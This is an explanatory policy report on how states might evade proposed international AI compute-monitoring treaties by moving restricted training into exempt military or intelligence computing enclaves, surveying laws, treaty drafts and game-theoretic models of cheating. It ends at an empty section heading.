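# Moving Restricted AI Training into Classified Government Computing to Avoid Monitoring

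## Compute monitoring and the exempt enclave

Compute monitoring means checking how many AI chips exist, where they are and what their owners use them for, to verify limits on AI training. Researchers have proposed it as the basis for international agreements that would ban or license the largest training runs. Such agreements would mainly affect commercial data centers, but military and intelligence agencies also run data centers and have reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. If an agreement exempts these sites from ordinary monitoring, a state could continue forbidden training there. Moving restricted training from monitored computers to such a site is called displacement.

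No agreement of this kind was in force in December 2026. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compared eight schemes, all of them proposals, and an Uppsala University brief on inspections (June 2026) still referred to "a future AI treaty". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote one of the fullest drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Nobody has therefore observed a state evading such a treaty, and researchers' knowledge of displacement comes from calculation, older arms control, and the wording of laws and drafts.

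### Chips, operations and thresholds

The AI models behind commercial chatbots consist of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set during training. Computers run the model on a batch of data, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat. Each round takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

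The usual yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents computes as fast as 1,000 of these chips, whatever hardware it actually holds. H100-equivalents therefore measure speed, while FLOP measure the total work done, and a simple product connects them:

training FLOP = H100-equivalents × 989 trillion × utilization × seconds

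The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Utilization is the share of their rated speed that chips reach in practice. At 50% utilization, a single H100 would need about 640 years to do that much computation, and two thousand would need just under four months.

Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, requires many chips for a long time. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and note that by early 2025 leading developers were already nearing hundreds of thousands. Developers pack the chips together behind very fast connections because they must constantly exchange results during training. But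 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that better methods of distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, at separate sites, carry out one large run.

A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a run is banned or needs approval and monitoring. The drafts that name a figure for an outright ban set it between 10^24 and 10^27. The threshold is a proxy for what governments care about, which is what a model can do. Scher and Abecassis's group would rather limit that directly, but nobody can predict it with confidence before training, whereas anyone can estimate the computation. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models every year.

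### The steps of monitoring

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, argues for monitoring computing power because frontier training requires chips, which fill conspicuous buildings and which governments can withhold and inspectors can count. Data and algorithms, by contrast, take up little room and can be copied in moments. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes monitoring training compute as the most straightforward of the verifiable limits on AI.

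Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitors would follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly until technicians install it in a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this tracking workable at present because so few firms make the chips, their memory and the machines that print them that governments could halt production as a last resort.

Chips already in use are harder to track because authorities would have to find them through compulsory reporting, sales records, intelligence and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but that doesn't show where the chips are, and the large data centers it has identified hold only 15 percent of the total.

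Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would next have 120 days to bring every chip cluster above a small size into declared sites and to hand over a register with locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners, but small clusters might have to move.

Inspectors, cameras and power meters would then monitor how the chips are used. Operators would declare what they ran, and verifiers would rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart describe this as a kind of bookkeeping, in which an operator accounts for its chip-hours until too few remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Much of the equipment does not exist yet. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that states could verify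 rules on data-center AI within a few years with serious effort, but see severe political obstacles in sensitive fields such as weapons.

Compute accounting can rule out restricted training only on chips whose usage records are open to verifiers. It does not cover chip-hours at sites that verifiers may not enter, so it cannot show whether training has been moved there.

### Why states want some sites left out

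An exempt enclave is a military or intelligence computing site that an agreement or law leaves wholly or partly outside ordinary compute monitoring. Outsiders know the site exists but not what happens inside it. Some drafts of these rules would replace full inspection at such sites with lighter checks. Several governments already operate classified AI computing.

The most serious reason for an exemption is that verification could reveal secrets. A verifier needs the code and the data to rerun a sample of a workload. An intelligence agency's data would show whom it watches and which communications it can intercept, and a military's might include lists of targets. Cryptographic methods and jointly secured computers could limit what a verifier learns, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the confidentiality features of current chips would hold against every state. Agencies can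 also object that some large computers aren't used for AI, and Scher and colleagues accept that some sensitive sites would exceed the size limit in their draft while doing unrelated work.

The UN board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is most severe where disclosing a site's location or computing capacity could expose other strategic information. For example, a rival that knows how much computing power an agency has can guess how much intercepted material the agency can process.

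Revealing where data centers are could also help an enemy attack them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, and that Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iranian missiles later hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain again, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. The danger is real, but it is a weak argument for total secrecy, because data centers are hard to conceal and a capable enemy probably knows where the large ones are. Baker and colleagues add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the same risk.

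These reasons protect different things, so there are options between full inspection and full exemption. A capacity cap would limit the computing power that one enclave, or all of a state's enclaves together, may hold. A declared inventory would list the number and types of AI chips in each enclave and allow some form of checking. Neither measure requires anyone to look at the secret work.

### Three ways around a limit

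A state that wants to exceed a training threshold could try to cheat in a monitored data center, where it would face the full monitoring system. It could also avoid that system in three ways.

A state can build an undeclared site, a data center whose existence it hides. It has to keep the chips out of the production count and disguise the building, its electricity supply and its cooling, because discovery of the site would by itself prove a breach. Other states would search with their own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing ("national technical means"), which need no permission from the suspected state. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can mostly find sites of that size if nobody is hiding them, but they cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it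 tried to.

A state could instead openly withdraw from the agreement and train what it likes. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its larger chip clusters. They would also permit sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against a state that went on to build dangerous systems. A state could ignore the notice period, but the other states would almost certainly notice if it expelled the inspectors. A short breakout time would limit their response, since this is the time a state needs to complete a prohibited training run once it starts to break the rules.

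A state that trains restricted AI in an exempt enclave does not have to hide a building or announce anything. The other parties know about the site and expect it to have fences, armed guards, high-voltage lines and AI chips, since these are all part of its lawful work. Satellite images that would expose an undeclared site therefore show nothing improper here. The state only has to conceal what the chips are computing, and the exemption already does that.

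Baker and colleagues separate the search for hidden computers from the check on how known ones are used, and an exempt enclave is known but unchecked. They also point out that a rational cheater picks the route least likely to be detected, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Whether the enclave is that part depends on how much computing it is allowed to hold and how much of its activity can be seen from outside. Wasil and colleagues divide verification into national technical means, methods that need access, and methods that need special hardware. A full exemption gives a cheater an advantage by removing the second group and probably the third.

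### An imaginary displacement

Suppose a state has joined an agreement that limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP but does not cap the computing capacity of exempt enclaves. Its leading AI company trains within the limit, in a data center with meters and inspectors. Its defense ministry runs an exempt enclave with 4,000 H100-equivalents, where analysts process satellite images and translate intercepted calls. The government becomes convinced that a rival is cheating and orders a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the limit.

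The ministry first calculates that all 4,000 of its existing chips, running at half their rated speed, would need almost ten months for the training run, and that the intelligence work would have to stop for that time. So it orders 8,000 more, citing the growing volume of satellite imagery. Monitors track every new chip, so they record the sale and correctly list the enclave as the destination. Contractors raise the site's power supply from about 4 megawatts to 12 and add cooling. So far the state has broken no rule, and its breakout time has not begun.

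The company then lends the ministry dozens of engineers, who obtain security clearances and stop publishing. They bring the training code and data on storage drives, which are so small that this is the easiest part of the operation. Work at the company's own data center continues within the limit. The inspectors there account for every chip-hour and correctly report that the site complies.

The forbidden run begins on 10,000 of the enclave's chips while the other 2,000 continue the earlier intelligence work. At half speed, the run takes 117 days. Outside observers could see that the enclave uses much more electricity than it did a year earlier, but it would also do so if the ministry really were processing more images. The engineers and their superiors know about the run, and one of them might disclose it. Scher and colleagues include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers among their options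 partly because foreign intelligence services may be unable to see into military facilities.

When the run ends, the engineers spend a few more weeks refining and testing the model. The finished model is a file that the ministry could copy to any large computer in the country. The ministry keeps it in the enclave because inspectors who found it on monitored chips would ask for the record of its training run.

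## What laws and treaty drafts exempt

A law or treaty can leave out military computing in four ways. It can exempt work with a military purpose, whoever does it. It can exempt an operator, such as a defense ministry, or a place, such as an army base. Or it can apply to everyone but restrict what inspectors may see at sensitive sites. Existing laws mostly exempt by purpose or operator. Treaty proposals exempt much less because they are designed to stop states from cheating, though some barely mention the military.

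None of the existing laws sets up international compute monitoring, but they are still a guide to what governments will accept. Negotiators of a future treaty would probably start with wording their governments have already approved.

### Exemptions by purpose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army or a private contractor does the work. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act does apply to a system that a company sells to both an army and hospitals, and to a military system once the police adopt it.

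The exemption is less clear for general-purpose models, which the Act treats separately from the finished systems that companies build on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. The military exemption mentions only systems, while the same article's exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, the Act therefore leaves a company's duties for a general-purpose model in place even if armies are among its customers.

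This reading would do little to stop training from moving into classified computing. The duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of commercial activity. A defense ministry that trains a model in its own data center and keeps it there does not supply it to anyone. The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, regardless of which body they entrust with the work, so a government could probably shield a contractor from these duties if it trained a model for that government alone.

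The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. It completely excludes "matters relating to national defence". A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. The convention has no training threshold and no inspectors, so a state would gain little by moving a training run to escape it. But anyone who wants to keep defense out of a stricter treaty could cite it as a precedent.

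### Exemptions by operator

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about the models' safety and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. A US state generally cannot regulate federal agencies, so the Pentagon would be outside the law even without an exemption. SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

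A company that trains such a model itself remains a developer under SB 53, even if it uses government chips. If it lends its engineers to a federal agency that runs the training, as in the hypothetical above, the agency is arguably the developer, in which case the law doesn't apply.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to compute monitoring. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate national security memorandum. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. While it was in force, the reports went only to the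 federal government. A government can learn from such reports what its companies are doing, but foreign governments get no information from them about that government's own computers.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals then before the US Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which a military would not need if it never released the model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The final law's definition of the developers it covers would determine whether a Commerce Department regulator could also inspect a Pentagon data center. US courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, so Congress would have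 to make clear that it intended the law to cover federal agencies.

### Exemptions by place

None of these laws exempts a place as such, but a treaty that exempted "military facilities" would, and that category could grow quickly. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reports that the US Army has offered land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, to commercial data center developers. The developers would hold long leases and have to build power plants. If the treaty exempted everything on a base, a company could carry out restricted training there without doing any work for the Army.

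*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible as good practice. A treaty could apply the same principle by exempting only computers the military itself operates, or by requiring commercial tenants to accept inspections wherever they are. Scher and colleagues mention that an agreement might instead treat all AI data centers as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. If that agreement exempted military sites, all AI data centers would be exempt.

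### Full coverage with lighter inspection

The treaty draft that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 contains no military exemption. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. This limit is lower because many of these models are freely available, and states can no longer prevent people from using them. Any new run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval.

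The draft requires any chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The limit follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at 50% utilization with 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs about twice as fast as 16-bit, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The rule also covers defense ministries' clusters. Exempting them would undo much of this design, since an enclave with 4,000 H100-equivalents could exceed 10^24 FLOP in six days, even with 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization.

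The draft allows more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" at sites sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues think this concession would make the agreement easier for militaries and intelligence agencies to accept, but they worry that other states would find the unequal treatment unfair. The coalition would still have to verify that the sites were not being used for dangerous AI work.

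The concession covers monitoring of chip use but not approval of training runs. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a state would have to show its training code and data to the coalition's technical body. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. The draft gives classified data some protection through supervised access, logs and a ban on removing data from the site. But a US intelligence agency that wanted to train even a medium-sized model on intercepted calls would need a Chinese official's signature. An agency seems unlikely to accept this, so a final treaty would probably have weaker rules for such sites than the draft.

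The draft's decision-making rules could also turn lighter inspection into a near-exemption for the two most powerful members. If the technical body cannot verify what a site's chips are doing, the chips must be switched off. But each member of the coalition's Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. The council must also agree unanimously to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own enclave. Other states could reject individual inspectors but would have no such veto.

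The technical body could also permit training runs above the ban's threshold for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe". This wording might cover some military projects, but the body would still oversee them, and either council member could veto them.

### Proposals that say little about the military

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls its recommendation Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the monitoring would work. The two governments would move almost all AI chips into licensed data centers called "whitesites", and each could send auditors to the other's sites. Equipment that might take one to two years to develop would show both governments what the chips were doing.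 Companies would continue to train models at the whitesites, up to a capability limit that the governments would raise together.

Guards would search people entering and leaving the whitesites for storage drives, and network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. These precautions are meant to stop AI systems from escaping, and they would also make it harder to take a model from a whitesite and train it further in an enclave.

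If all chips have to go to whitesites, military chips should go there too. But Astral Codex Ten's account has no separate rule for armed forces or intelligence agencies, and it mentions military AI training only as something a cheating state might do with hidden chips. The project's forecasters estimate that a state could hide 1.5 percent of its computing power and would then need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. Exempt military chips would add to this hidden share. If there were many of them, the state would need less time, and the plan would need a new estimate of how long the agreement could safely last.

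Two other proposals describe verification methods and contain no treaty text, so they have no exemption clauses. The Oxford report deliberately assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to regulate even this. Its methods are meant to work under those conditions. Baker and colleagues list military limits among the rules states might want to verify, and their plan to account for the use of all known AI data centers has no exception for military ones. But they deal only with large-scale computing, so smaller military clusters would escape their system even without an exemption.

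### Which exemption makes displacement easiest

An exemption by purpose makes displacement easiest because the state may not have to move anything. If defense work is exempt wherever it takes place, the state can declare that part of a commercial data center is used for defense work. To use an exemption by place, the state must get chips, electricity and cooling onto an exempt site. To use an exemption by operator, it must hand the training to an exempt agency.

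Inspectors would struggle to disprove a state's claim that it is training a model for military use. The computation needed to train a general-purpose model is much the same whether the model will later plan air strikes or write advertisements. To check the stated purpose, inspectors would have to see the data and plans that the exemption protects. An exemption like the EU's, which covers only exclusively military uses, would no longer apply if the state later released the model for civilian use, but a ministry could keep the model for itself without losing the exemption.

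An exemption by operator leaves more evidence than an exemption by purpose, such as chip sales to the ministry and the transfer of engineers. But it is almost as weak if it includes contractors, because a company could become exempt by signing a defense contract. An exemption by place hides everything inside the exempt area, but other states at least know where that area is. They can ask for a list of exempt bases and try to limit the number of chips on them.

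An exemption that lightens inspection but keeps the training limit helps a cheating state least. A forbidden run is then illegal even where inspectors see very little, and a whistleblower or an intercepted message could prove the violation. If the exemption removes both the inspections and the limit, the same run is lawful, so a whistleblower has no violation to report.

### Should a treaty exempt the military?

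Apart from the need to protect secrets, the main argument for an exemption is that governments may not sign an agreement without one. They excluded defense even from the Council of Europe's convention, which has no inspectors. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes Plan A but thinks some cooperation with China is possible, including "managed access to declared civilian clusters". Such an agreement could still cover most of the largest training runs as long as companies carry them out. States have accepted partial agreements before, such as the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

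Friedman also objects to Plan A's proposal to deter cheating by making data centers deliberately vulnerable to attack. This vulnerability could tempt a state to strike first or to destroy the data centers during a false alarm. A military that relied on its data centers in wartime would have a particularly strong reason to keep them out of the plan.

An agreement could fail even if it exempted only 1 percent of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. One percent of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips would be 200,000, which is enough for a very large training run. Scher and colleagues also expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, which an exemption would let both countries do legally.

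Exemptions also limit what other states can infer from a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that when a state will not cooperate with verification, others can presume that it is breaking the rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement can even make the refusal itself a violation. But a state has the right to refuse verification at an exempt site, so others cannot treat its refusal there as evidence of a violation.

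The need for secrecy is a good reason to restrict what inspectors see, but not to exempt the military from the training limit. The political argument for an exemption is stronger, because a treaty that covers only companies may be the only one available. Such a treaty could slow commercial AI development, but neither government could be sure that the other's military was observing the same limit.

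## The theory of when a state would move training

A government that wants a model above the training threshold has four options. It can comply and do without the model, train it in an exempt enclave, train it at an undeclared site, or leave the agreement and train it openly. Simple mathematical models show which facts would matter most in this choice.

### A condition for moving

Let G be what the state would gain from the restricted model, compared with complying. K is the cost of moving the training into an enclave, p is the chance that other states detect it, and L is what the state would lose if they did. Moving beats complying when

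G > K + p × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 10, K is 2 and L is 30. The state gains 8 after costs and risks losing 30, so it breaks even when p is 8/30, or about 27 percent. It moves training if it thinks detection is less likely than that. Monitoring that would miss most violations can still deter this state, because the loss is three times the gain.

The state also has to compare moving with the other two ways of getting the model. The numbers in this table are invented too.

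| Option | G | K | p | L | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Exempt enclave | 10 | 2 | 15% | 30 | 3.5 |
| Undeclared site | 10 | 5 | 40% | 30 | −7 |
| Open withdrawal | 8 | 0 | 100% | 12 | −4 |

An undeclared site costs more and is easier to detect because the state has to hide the building itself. Open withdrawal brings a smaller penalty if the agreement allows it, but also a smaller gain, since rivals would resume their own training. In this example, the enclave is the only option better for the state than complying. If other states could raise the chance of detection there to 30 percent, the enclave's value would fall to −1 and the state would comply.

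*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) derives a condition of the same form from a model in which one state can arm secretly and another can respond by arming or going to war. There, G is the chance that the secret program succeeds times the improvement in the state's bargaining position if it does. L is the value of the deal that the cheater forfeits, so it is small for a state that gets little from the agreement. Coe and Vaynman assume that the rival learns of a new weapon as soon as it exists, so even a successful cheater loses the deal. A state could keep a trained AI system secret for much longer, so cheating with AI may be more tempting than their model implies.

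A state that expects the agreement to fail anyway also has less to lose if caught. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project gives its Plan A about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose the penalty of 30 in the example came entirely from losing the agreement's future benefits. A government that gave the agreement even odds of surviving would expect to lose only 15 if caught, and the break-even chance of detection would double to 53 percent.

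### Detection in time

Detection deters only if it comes early enough for other states to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time, and a country that keeps pausing while its rival advances gets 0.6. These numbers are illustrative and not derived from evidence.

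A secret advance is worth 0.7 more than complying (3.2 minus 2.5), and timely detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2 (3.2 minus 1.0). The break-even chance of detection is therefore 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. At that level, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Monitoring that barely deters a calculating government gives poor protection against one that misjudges the odds or likes to gamble. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

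The time available also shrinks. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with its paused rival. After two years of full compliance by both sides, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries would have kept adding chips. The monitoring needed for deterrence would roughly double over those two years.

Using the same numbers, suppose monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, and an exemption for one group of sites halves the rate at which monitoring produces findings about them. The chance of catching a secret advance there within 12 months falls from 32 to 17 percent. Cheating is then worth about 2.8, compared with 2.5 for complying.

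### What an enclave changes

The chance of detection is the term that an enclave changes most, since the exemption already conceals what the chips are computing.

An enclave costs less than an undeclared site because the building, power supply and guards are already there. An exempt enclave would also have a legal supply of chips, so the state could openly replace those that wear out. MIRI, whose researchers wrote the 2025 draft agreement, expects the number of hidden chips to fall over time as they break. But an enclave is a more expensive and awkward place to train a model than a commercial data center.

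The gain may also be smaller. If the enclave has too few chips to train the model the state wants, and this halves G to 5 in the first example, the break-even chance of detection drops from 27 to 10 percent. A capacity cap would therefore discourage displacement even if it did not improve detection. But secrecy can raise G, because rivals do not try to match a model they have never heard of.

L is low if the exemption lifts the training limit as well as the inspections, because the state would then face only some embarrassment and distrust if discovered. With L at 5, the break-even chance of detection would be 160 percent, so the state would move training even if detection were certain.

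### The costs of moving

A classified project needs people the government trusts with secrets. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that standard background checks for US government work can take months or years. By some measures, almost half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and an American project might be unable to clear many of them. Others might refuse to take part. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

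Losing such people could slow a project considerably. MIRI roughly estimates that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present rate. But a state may not have to move all of them. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, points out that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to a frontier model's full parameters. Only the small groups that handle those parameters would need strict isolation. Their colleagues could keep developing methods outside, unless the agreement also restricted research.

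Isolation slows the training that a state does move. Computers in the most secure facilities have no connection to outside networks, so staff must check new code and data and carry them in. Staff also have no access to millions of customers whose use would show how the model fails. Managers divide secret projects into compartments, and few people have access to more than one, so an engineer with a problem may not be allowed to ask the person who has already solved it.

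The need for secure buildings is another obstacle. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on how the United States could build such AI securely, concludes that developers cannot add security afterwards. It calls for a new data center and warns that essential infrastructure takes years to obtain. A state that already has large classified data centers would have much less to build than one starting from nothing, so the same exemption would be worth more to the major military powers than to other members of the agreement.

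Fewer chips mean slower training and fewer experiments, but the effect on research is less clear. MIRI cites early findings that developers produced about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A small enclave could therefore discover better methods, though it might lack the chips to test them at full scale.

The staffing costs will probably fall once AI systems can do much of the research themselves, because a state could then run many copies of an existing model inside the enclave without obtaining security clearances for them. MIRI warns that research restrictions will become harder to verify at that point.

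### Why some technologies resist arms control

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to AI. They explain the success or failure of arms control by two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

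If outsiders cannot tell the uses apart, they need closer inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is highly integrated, those inspections reveal many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. The two properties give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreement possible if states verify from afar or restrict inspections |
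| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones: agreement very unlikely |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination at the bottom right a "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies and found almost no arms control agreements there. They expect military AI to fall in this zone too.

Classified computing fits the dead zone even better than commercial AI does, at least if the agreement limits what the chips may compute. Restricted training and lawful intelligence work use the same chips, and operators can switch between them by loading different software. Establishing that a site is military would not help inspectors, because both uses are military. They would have to examine the work itself, which could expose the secrets of every agency that shares the enclave.

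Coe and Vaynman's model includes a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because the parties could make monitoring good enough. With the trade-off, there may be no level of access that satisfies both sides. The problem is worst at military bases and in closed states, where inspectors would see the most secrets.

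The theory is more favorable to limits on the number of chips. Inspectors can count chips without determining what they are for, so limiting them is more like limiting warships. Daley places AI computing between the easy and hard cases for a similar reason. A large cluster is a visible industrial installation, but outsiders cannot see which of its many uses is under way.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence cannot settle whether such a count would work, because they studied complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. Most of the technologies they excluded are not limited by any treaty, but they think states had little to gain from limiting them. If governments came to see frontier AI as a serious danger, they would have much more to gain from limiting chips.

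### How suspicion spreads

A state may prefer that nobody trains restricted models but still move its own training into classified computing because it suspects a rival is training them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but does better by defecting if it expects the other to defect. In Gan's model, two countries racing instead of pausing is an equilibrium even with good monitoring, meaning neither can do better by pausing alone.

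Gan's payoffs also show how strongly a country must suspect its rival of cheating before cheating becomes its own better choice. Suppose each country has a 50 percent chance of catching the other in time. A country that complies gets 2.5 if its rival complies and 0.8 on average if its rival cheats. A country that cheats gets 2.1 on average if its rival complies and 1.0 if its rival cheats. Complying is the better choice unless the country thinks its rival is more than 67 percent likely to be cheating. If the chance of detection is 35 percent, that threshold falls to just over 21 percent.

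Exemptions make a state less likely to catch its rival cheating and give it more reason to suspect that the rival is cheating. When a state sees its rival enlarge an exempt site, it may enlarge its own as a precaution, and the rival will find that equally suspicious.

Better monitoring technology may not stop a state from moving its training into classified computing. Daley describes a loop in which a state shares less data because it fears espionage, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and that demand increases the fear of espionage. AI can analyze monitoring data to find violations, but the same analysis could reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that use technical means to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, but concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined government.

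Suspicion could also lead to war before anyone has trained anything dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. The state knows whether it would use this advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not. The state can try to signal restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack while it still can. An enclave full of unexplained chips would make that signal harder to believe. Accepting a cap on those chips might be convincing, because a state that planned to dominate its rival would lose more by accepting it than a state that did not.

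### Would leaders who fear AI cheat?

Many proposals for strict limits assume that governments will sign only if they think advanced AI could kill everyone. The argument is that such governments would not want to build it in secret either. MIRI thinks that leaders who shared even part of its concern would accept invasive verification and spend billions of dollars improving it, because they would see superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, whoever built it.

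The opposing argument is that leaders who think AI is very dangerous will agree on a low limit but will still be tempted to exceed it. A state that trains a model slightly above the limit gains an advantage over its rivals while adding only a little to the danger. The agreement can therefore collapse even if nobody wants superintelligence, because each violation can look small and safe to the government that commits it.

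Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate when fear would be enough. They give the preserved balance of power a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If one state cheats, the race resumes, and cheating does not pay as long as

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

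If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as complying and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state should comply unless cheating would give it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. With fast detection, its chance would be closer to 50 percent, so the agreement would hold. If the chance of catastrophe were above one in three, a state should comply even if cheating made it certain to win.

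The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56 percent chance of victory is enough to justify cheating at the same 10 percent risk. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI, which makes racing more attractive than their model suggests. They add that a cheater with a large lead could use some of it to proceed more carefully, reducing the danger. This last objection is stronger for an enclave, because a state that trusted the enclave's secrecy might expect to avoid the race altogether.

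The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China favors international controls on AI because it intends to break them, while American courts would make the United States comply. Exempting the Pentagon would weaken this contrast, because courts could then enforce the agreement against American companies but not against the Pentagon. The condition for moving training is also the same for both governments, so evidence of China's bad intentions would not show that the United States could resist moving its own training.

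A state's position in the race probably matters more than its general attitude to AI. Daley thinks rivals would agree to warn each other of large training runs if they expected any lead to be short and emergency efforts to catch up to be expensive. But if a large lead could bring lasting dominance, the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring, however much the state behind wanted it. In all these models, fear of AI makes cheating less likely, but only a high estimate of the danger outweighs a strong desire to win.

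### Deterrence by threatened enforcement

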